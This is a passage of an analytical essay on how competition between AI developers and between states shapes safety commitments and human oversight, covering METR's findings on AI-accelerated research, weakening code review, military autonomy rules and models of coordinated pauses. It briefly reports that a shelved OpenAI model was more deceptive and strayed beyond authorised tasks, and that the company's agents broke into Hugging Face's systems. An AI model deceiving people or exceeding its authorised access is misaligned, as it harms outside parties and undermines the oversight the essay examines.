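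The argument that one company's safeguards achieve little if others have none is sound for some dangers but not for others. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected AI to design a weapon, a second unprotected AI gives them little more. But if the danger is mistakes that nobody catches, and each unreviewed AI has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, removing the safeguards from a second AI raises the total risk from 10% to 19%. A rival's carelessness can therefore justify weaker protection against misuse, but it is a poor reason for a company to stop reviewing its own AI.

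These clauses resemble the strategy of starting safe and then copying the opponent. OpenAI's clause allows only partial copying, because OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival. If every developer kept to that condition, none could relax first, and any decline would have to start with a developer that had no such policy. The requirement to confirm what a rival has done also matters, because a developer that reacts to rumours could set off a decline by mistake.

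Competition convincingly explains these clauses, because a company without rivals would have no use for them. It explains Anthropic's larger change in February 2026 less fully. Anthropic also said that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had not acted, and that a single company could not meet some of the strictest requirements. A monopolist would have faced the first problem too. A clause also shows only what a company allows itself to do. It would be stronger evidence if a developer lowered a specific safeguard soon after a rival's release and said why.

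An earlier case at Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell why a company changed a safety commitment. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and that the company had since defined the capabilities that would require the fourth level. But it had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it promised in 2023.

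Pressure to release the model and the difficulty of writing tests for abilities that no AI yet had may each have played a part. Anthropic gave the model stronger protections than any of its earlier models, which suggests that the company was not simply cutting safety to save time.

### How far AI has sped up research at Anthropic

Developers increasingly use AI to build better AI, which speeds up the race and gives people more work to oversee. METR examined this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to staff, internal data and results from unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

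The main measurement was an index that combines the results of many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered this number very uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

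The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls, estimating that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and a company does not speed up twelvefold just because individual tasks do.

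A company with no rivals would also use AI that made its researchers more productive, so competition need not be the reason for any of this. But the acceleration means that companies with rivals lose more by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, suppose safety work advances at half the speed of racing. If racing then doubles in speed and safety work does not speed up, the hazard must be three times as high before two firms would rather pace together than race.

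The influence of rivals is clearer in what Anthropic kept secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster.

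Both reasons depend on having competitors. The second is also a safety argument, because publishing the methods could speed up the whole race. An outsider can't tell how much each reason mattered, but the public loses the same information either way. Race models tend to omit this harm from competition, since they usually treat safety as a result of how much time or money a developer spends on it.

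Anthropic's public reports also lagged behind METR's findings. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its case about the risks of automated research, partly because the report relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey. METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

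METR said that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to a quotation in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

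A company in a race has a motive to understate its progress, since admitting it may trigger stricter safeguards or alert rivals. But this kind of progress is hard to measure, and METR's researchers were unsure how to interpret the data. Anthropic had also invited METR in and let it publish an unwelcome conclusion, which is evidence against deliberate concealment.

### Who reviews the work

The acceleration matters more for human control if people have stopped checking what the AI produces. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure overstates the gain in productivity, but somebody still has to review the extra code. An engineer who needed an hour a day to check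 a colleague's code in 2024 would now need eight hours.

Anthropic acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change before it can be merged. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. People had missed all of those bugs, so the tool is a useful addition. But the test left out the bugs that people did catch, so it can't show that the tool could replace human reviewers.

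Staff also correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the code is better, and its other measures of Claude's success support this. But staff would also intervene less often if they were checking the code less closely. Planting known errors would help distinguish between the two explanations.

People still direct most of the research. METR's interviews suggested that AI mainly assisted researchers and that its fully autonomous contributions were still limited, though likely to grow. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own estimate from September. That share is large for work that people did almost entirely themselves a few years ago, but humans still lead or share the lead on the rest.

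A monopolist would face the same bottleneck, because people need time to read code even if it costs almost nothing to write. Competition increases what a developer loses by waiting for that review. Anthropic comes close to confirming this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. The company expects these measurements to change if developers coordinate on pacing. If so, the current division of work between people and AI is partly a response to other companies.

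Anthropic also says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thinks a pause by one company would mostly change which company leads. A firm could say it would join a verified pause in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, and it doesn't have to do anything until somebody builds a way to verify one.

Outside oversight of Anthropic has increased in one respect. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October 2026 that six METR staff had received company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Anthropic was then preparing to go public, and investors may value an independent check. Competition for money and trust can therefore support oversight, at least the kind that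 outsiders can see.

### When developers held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

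OpenAI accepted a delay to a finished product even though it had strong rivals. This is a counterexample to the claim that companies in a race release whatever they have. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that OpenAI had also paused parts of its frontier development earlier in the year, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Self-interest could explain much of this. Customers don't want an AI that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so much of the harm from a bad release would have fallen on OpenAI itself. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it had less to lose by waiting. And after the Hugging Face break-in, another incident could have damaged its reputation more than a missed release. An insurer keeps its reviewers for the same reason when errors cost it enough money.

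The delay was also fairly short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and said that it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. The company kept its standard but did not wait for a much safer model. Shelving a release also does not by itself stop a company from using the model internally, where AI speeds up research. A harder test would be a fault that harmed outsiders but left customers satisfied, in a model that put its developer ahead of all its competitors.

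### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Some insiders think the companies are not showing nearly enough restraint. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in 2026 because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI to build systems that people may be unable to control. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives".

Axios quoted no formal reply from Anthropic, but Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, answered publicly. He said Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

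Two days before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had conceded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI also told Axios that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents. None of this refutes the charge that both companies were going too fast at the time.

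Coxon gave up his job, which makes his sincerity easy to believe. His resignation is weaker evidence of why the companies behaved as they did. He described a race, and people inside a company are well placed to see whether managers talk about rivals when they set deadlines. But even without rivals, managers might move just as fast because they expect enormous profits or believe that AI will soon cure diseases.

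How companies respond to proposed laws may help to tell these motives apart. A developer that cuts safety only because its rivals do should welcome a rule that binds them all. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company can have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, such as bad drafting or a failure to cover foreign competitors. But if a developer regularly opposes rules that would slow its rivals as much as itself, competition is probably not the main reason it doesn't slow down.

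## How governments and armed forces have behaved under competition

A state that falls behind its rivals may fear losing a war, whereas a company loses money, and no regulator has authority over rival states. Military competition is therefore a hard test of human control, even if every weapon obeys its owner.

### Why a state delegates to AI it controls

A faster opponent is the most obvious reason for armed forces to reduce human oversight. A ship's crew facing dozens of missiles at once may have only seconds to choose which to shoot down. When the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new military command for drones and other autonomous systems on 30 September 2026, he said "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026).

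Drones also lose contact with their operators. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explain that most drones need a continuous link to a person, which jamming, hills or distance can cut. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, makes the same case for autonomy in an Indo-Pacific war, where US forces might not have reliable communications. This is a problem for a plan that relies on corrigible AI, because even a drone designed to accept any correction can't be corrected if the order never arrives. Its designers therefore have to decide beforehand what it will do when it loses contact.

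Armed forces are also short of people. Bondar and Mande estimate that a typical Russian or Ukrainian strike takes three to six people for each small attack drone. At that rate, flying 1,000 drones at once would take 3,000 to 6,000 people. If each person supervised 20 drones, 50 people would be enough. But if each drone found a target every five minutes, each supervisor would have only 15 seconds per decision.

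Finally, a state may delegate because it fears what the other side is building, which is hard to know. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a fully autonomous drone, though Russia has come closest. Later in the same paper, they urge the United States to hurry because Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. A government that can't tell which claim is true will probably prepare as if Russia is already fielding them.

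### What happens when both sides speed up

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *When speed kills* (2019) that autonomous weapons could speed up fighting and reduce human control over it, and that a country that expects to lose quickly has more reason to strike first or to authorise its machines in advance. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, warned in *Army of None* (2018) of a "flash war", in which opposing systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. He had in mind the stock market's flash crash, when the exchange paused trading, but nobody can pause two opposing armies in that way.

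In an invented example, two navies confront each other for 30 days. On average, each navy's AI mistakes something harmless for an attack once every 100 days. An officer who reviews the alarms stops 95% of these mistakes before anyone fires, while an AI with authority to shoot acts on all of them. Any mistaken shot starts an exchange that does 20 units of damage to each side. Each navy also estimates a 10% chance of a real attack that would come too fast for review, and it would suffer another 60 units of damage if it responded late.

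| What the navies do | Chance of an accidental exchange | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep review | 3% | 6.6 each |
| One delegates to its AI | 27% | 5.4 for that navy, 11.4 for the other |
| Both delegate | 45% | 9.0 each |

Both navies delegate to AIs because they face a prisoner's dilemma. Both AIs would obey any order to stop, but the exchange of fire would have begun by the time an admiral understood what was happening.

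If the ships stayed far enough apart for an officer to review every alarm in time, there would be no danger of a late response. A navy that kept review would then lose 0.6 if the other navy kept it too and 5.4 if the other delegated. In either case, it would lose more by delegating. An agreement that gives people more time to review alarms can therefore work better than a promise to keep them in charge when they have no time to do so.

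In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The crew that fired on the first, a British Tornado, had about a minute to decide whether the system had correctly identified it as a missile. The human operators added little judgement of their own, and the US Defense Science Board later found that they had learned to trust the software.

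Military officers reasonably reply that no commander wants a weapon they cannot direct. An unpredictable weapon can kill friendly troops, waste ammunition or start a fight the commander was trying to avoid. Armed forces therefore have their own reasons to test weapons and to demand an off switch. This is a good reason to doubt that they would field AI they know to be unreliable. It is much less reassuring about speed, because both admirals in the example could fully direct their AI. Commanders also dislike weapons that fail to fire, so their wish for control won't always favour caution.

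### What US policy requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) contains the main American rules on autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve it before fielding.

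These officials approve types of weapon, not individual strikes. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this does not require a human in the loop, meaning someone who chooses each target. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. In a statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive's text supports the research service's reading.

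The senior review has several exemptions. One covers weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for other weapons "in cases of urgent military need". If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, the directive sensibly requires it to break off or ask for further instructions, though a drone without a radio link can only break off.

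It is hard to tell how much the review restrains anyone. After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense discussed an official statement implying that no weapon had yet gone through the review, because none had needed to or because those that did had received waivers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials would not discuss which weapons were under review. Congress can find out more, because the Pentagon must send it an annual report on lethal autonomous weapons until 2029. A legal provision summarised by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration. The Pentagon can keep details from the public by putting them in a classified annex.

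### How the policy changed in 2026

In April 2026, the US military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text anticipates a move from systems in which a human starts each action to systems in which AI starts actions while a human monitors. The stated reasons are the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI, which "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not choose or strike targets on its own. The doctrine and the official's response can both be true, since the doctrine concerns the future and the official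 was describing the present.

President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to make further changes to its directive on autonomous weapons, and required it to review the directive every year. No revised text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 rules remain the best available guide to who must approve what.

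The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This is close to corrigibility. But an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, suggests that the Pentagon may not always use that ability. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the auditors surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage.

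The office that teaches staff about those principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Bondar and Mande report that the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group for 2027, so it could surely have afforded seven more people. The vacancies look more like a choice about priorities than a result of competitive pressure.

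Other changes make delay harder to justify. On 28 September, Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation, and every refusal goes to a higher authority. The memo doesn't change the rules for using these weapons, and slow approval can get soldiers killed. But officials who know their refusals will be sent up the chain have a reason to approve doubtful cases.

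The Pentagon is also moving quickly to set up its new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The officials planning it want new powers from Congress, but noted that the defence secretary can delegate existing ones if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

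Some lawmakers want to extend oversight instead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House committee's bill that would apply the directive to mission planning. Bondar and Mande similarly want the directive to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons. Their concern is reasonable, because a human operator who fires at whatever the software recommends may exercise less judgement than the directive was meant to ensure. But they also want the United States to adopt such software faster.

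### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic came into conflict over human control of AI. The Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. It later asked to use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but thought that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The Congressional Research Service noted in April 2026 that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon.

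Anthropic's limit would have kept a person involved in the decision to attack, and only Anthropic could have waived it. Under the Pentagon's terms, the directive would have applied, and the Pentagon could have waived the senior review. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors.

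Two courts have since reached different conclusions. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a designation under one law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under another, as Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority based its decision partly on Anthropic having trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had passed the law to deal with threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that was open about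 its safety restrictions.

Both sides could say they wanted AI under human control, but they disagreed about which humans should control it. An AI that refuses a soldier's order because its developer trained it to may be perfectly corrigible to that developer. The Pentagon's objection is serious, since no army can depend on a weapon that a company might disable during a battle. NSPM-11 therefore requires that no company be able to disable military AI or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. But the people who built the system, and who may understand its weaknesses best, then lose their power to refuse a dangerous use, although officers, courts and Congress keep theirs.

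Competition between suppliers weakened Anthropic's position, because the Pentagon had three other suppliers under contract. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, which other companies will have noticed. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026), reads NSPM-11 as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. But rivalry with other states does not explain everything the Pentagon did, because it could have dropped Anthropic and bought AI elsewhere without also trying to stop its contractors from working with the company.

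### China's position and the United Nations talks

Less is known about Chinese policy. In 2018, China told a United Nations meeting that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. It defined these weapons very narrowly, as those that operate without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon with a working off switch would fall outside this definition, so the ban would permit every corrigible weapon, however little anyone supervised it. In 2022, China proposed distinguishing unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, and again treated the inability to stop a weapon as a mark of the unacceptable kind.

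China does not appear to have published anything comparable to the US directive. Outsiders therefore can't say which Chinese officials must approve an autonomous weapon, or whether anyone can waive the requirement. This secrecy makes it easy for others to assume that oversight is weak. In NSPM-11, the White House claims that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but it names no country and offers no evidence.

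An international treaty could have required human approval everywhere. When members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed opening negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. About 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing *The Guardian*, reports that Russia dragged out the talks, which ran through the night to 21 November.

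At UN talks on AI weapons, members agreed only to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, without committing to make it binding. The talks therefore created no requirement for human approval that a member could later waive. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Even if each member had an independent 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only 28%.

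The willing majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. Countries without powerful enemies can keep such a rule at little risk, but a country that borders a non-member may decide that keeping it is too dangerous.

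### Why the White House rejected a slowdown

The same fear of a rival shapes policy on AI development in general. When the heads of leading AI companies called for slower progress in September 2026, the White House rejected the idea because of competition with China, although Trump signed a voluntary accord with AI companies later that month. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. *The New York Times* reported on 14 September that he thought a smart president was all that was needed to rein in AI.

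Rivalry is a good reason not to slow down alone for long, because China could use the time to catch up. It is a weaker objection to a pause that both countries could verify, since a leader that stops at the same time as its rival keeps its lead. If Trump is right that the United States is ahead, it might be able to delay briefly for safety tests and still stay ahead. His argument therefore depends on whether China would pause too and whether anyone could verify that it had.

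Analysts disagree about whether China is racing to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, argues that China does not yet appear bent on doing so. It recommends that the United States improve safety, both on its own and with others, and avoid provoking a race. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 gives this view some support, because it concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. But Chinese companies may be more ambitious. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive announced that his company was aiming for superintelligence.

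China also has reasons to doubt American restraint. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A Chinese official who read that recommendation and Trump's remarks could easily conclude that an offer to pause was a trick, or an attempt to keep China in second place. So China's failure to slow down now would be weak evidence that it would refuse a verified deal. Nobody will know much more until one government makes a specific offer and says how the other could verify compliance.

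### The promise about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not specify who must decide. In the United States, it is the president. The commitment has no waiver procedure, but it isn't legally binding, so either government could abandon it. In December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires human action.

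The promise was possible largely because both sides gave up so little by making it. Leaders want to make this decision themselves, and it is a single decision, whereas a drone war requires thousands every day. Speed also matters less than it might seem, because a country whose submarines would survive a surprise attack can wait, find out what happened and still retaliate. Waiting can be valuable, as it was in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

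The statement does not stop either country from using AI to detect attacks or recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might rely heavily on the recommendation. Rendall and his co-authors also doubt that every nuclear power would keep humans in charge, and expect automation to appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. They point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. People familiar with it have said that officers in a bunker would make the final decision to launch, so it may have been less automatic than its name suggests.

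Verifying the promise would be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but they have no comparable way to check for hidden code, and neither country would let the other study the software that controls its nuclear forces, since this could reveal how to disable them. Each could show the other how its crews handle an order during a test launch, explain which steps require a person, and invite questions about its training and exercises. This would prove that a human procedure exists, but not that there is no automatic system alongside it.

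This promise does not need perfect verification. If China secretly automated its launch decisions, the United States would be in more danger from a Chinese error, but it would gain nothing by automating its own launches as long as its submarines could survive an attack. Each country does best by keeping a human in charge, whatever the other does. This is not true of the two navies, because they have only seconds to respond.

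That could change if AI made it possible to find and destroy submarines and mobile launchers, as some analysts fear. A leader who might lose the whole arsenal by waiting would have a reason to delegate the launch decision. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. But the belief that a first strike might work could still make leaders quicker to act in a crisis, so both countries have an interest in keeping their submarines hard to find.

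## How to choose and test a rule that keeps oversight in place

The American and Chinese promise about nuclear launches needs little enforcement because each country has its own reasons to keep it. Most rules for AI are harder to keep, because a competitor that ignores them can take business from those who comply. To judge whether a rule would hold, it helps to ask five questions in this order:

1. What does the rule limit?
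2. Whom does it bind?
3. How would anyone notice a breach?
4. How soon would they notice?
5. What would happen to the offender?

If a rule does badly on one of the first questions in the list, its answers to the rest can be irrelevant. Suppose a regulator requires the two insurers to employ people to approve claims. Inspectors can easily count the reviewers, but if the reviewers approve everything they see, the rule doesn't preserve oversight. If the rule applied to only one insurer, customers could move to the other.

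The penalty has to grow with the time it takes to notice a breach. If an insurer saves $1,000 a day by breaking the rule and inspectors take 100 days on average to find out, the fine has to exceed $100,000. If they take ten days, a little over $10,000 is enough. An AI company that could win a race before anyone noticed the breach probably wouldn't be deterred by any fine.

### How monitoring and trust affect a halt

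Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Racing to Ruin* that faster detection doesn't always make a rule easier to keep. In their model, each of two firms advances at full speed until it stops for good, whereas the firms in their *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can change speed at any time. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is still developing, and it ends both firms' profits.

The paper's simplest case has a constant hazard, λ, and keeps α and β from the earlier model. α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If λ is below α, a firm does better to continue regardless of what its rival does. If λ is above α, it would rather stop, provided that its rival stops too. In that case, with instant detection, both firms stop immediately, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and will have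 no reason to go on alone.

If detection takes time, the firm that stops first loses ground while the danger continues. Racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than (λ − α + β)/(*r*α), where *r* is the discount rate. In one of the paper's examples, α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1 and *r* = 0.1. If these are annual rates, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years, so slow detection alone is not much of an obstacle. But the hazard in this example is extreme, with a 63% chance of disaster in a single year of racing.

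Distrust is a bigger problem. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be a type that never stops. The table applies their formulas to the same example, assuming each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The values are multiples of a firm's current annual profit.

| Average delay in noticing that a rival has stopped | Stop on an agreed date | Agree to stop, but wait for proof that the rival has | Stop first, without an agreement | Neither firm ever stops |
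|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When the delay is four years, a firm that expects a willing rival to stop on the agreed date should stop then too, because waiting for proof would mean years of extra danger. When the delay is one year, waiting adds so little danger that it becomes the better choice. Both firms see this, so the agreement collapses. Neither will stop first, because continuing to race is worth more (1.18) than stopping first (1.07). At six months, stopping first becomes slightly better than racing forever. Better monitoring, by shortening the delay, therefore undoes the agreement to stop together before it makes stopping first worthwhile.

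Greater trust would prevent the collapse. If each firm believed there was a 20% chance that its rival was willing to stop, the agreed date would hold at all three delays. It would also hold if any firm that missed it were certain to be fined a quarter of a year's profit. A rule should therefore make all firms stop at once, as a trading halt does, and penalize those that stop late, rather than let each firm wait for proof that the other has stopped.

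The model leaves out some ways real halts could go wrong. A firm that can restart might threaten to do so to keep its rival from racing, but Fudenberg and Koh note that such threats could also sustain a race. They also consider danger that remains after development stops. Firms then weigh only the extra danger from going further, and those already facing severe danger have less to lose. This case is closer to the problem of lost oversight, because a halt in AI research will not bring back loan officers at banks that have already handed their lending to AI.

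### What a common limit on speed would achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, estimates how much safer AI development could be under a common rule that binds every competitor. It follows three labs through a takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, and 5% goes to safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months, and its models speed up research as they improve. A lab that spends half its computing power on capability research finishes in 18 months, while one that spends a quarter finishes in 22.1 months. Halving the share adds only 4.1 months because the lab's total computing power keeps growing.

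Danger comes from both using a powerful model and training a stronger one. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts both dangers at every later stage to about 36% of what they would have been. Delay gives a lab more time to learn before each stage, but also exposes it to each stage for longer. Gan calls the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month. When all three labs race, this value totals 0.083 over the whole takeoff.

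A lab that delays alone for a month lowers the total hazard by about 0.028, only a third of the 0.083 reduction if all three labs delay together. The delay also lowers its expected payoff by about 0.25% because the money arrives later, and by another 2.5% because its chance of winning the commercial prize falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the cost and the benefit cancel out, which leaves the lab no reason to slow down. If all three delay together, nobody's chance of winning changes, and the only cost is the 0.25%.

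With *V* for the value of a month, *N* for the number of labs and *r* for the monthly discount rate, racing labs settle where

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

while labs under a common rule slow down until *V* = *r*. Here κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Gan's main results are:

| What the labs do | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
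|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| All race, but each must spend 25% on safety | 75% | not reported | 53.6% |
| One lab nearly stops, and its rivals respond | 35% at each rival | not reported | 57% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

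The common rule with no time limit leaves capability research only 0.06% of computing power, which almost stops it. Few governments would consider a rule this strict, though it produces the most impressive figure in the table. A rule that could delay the end by no more than a year would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

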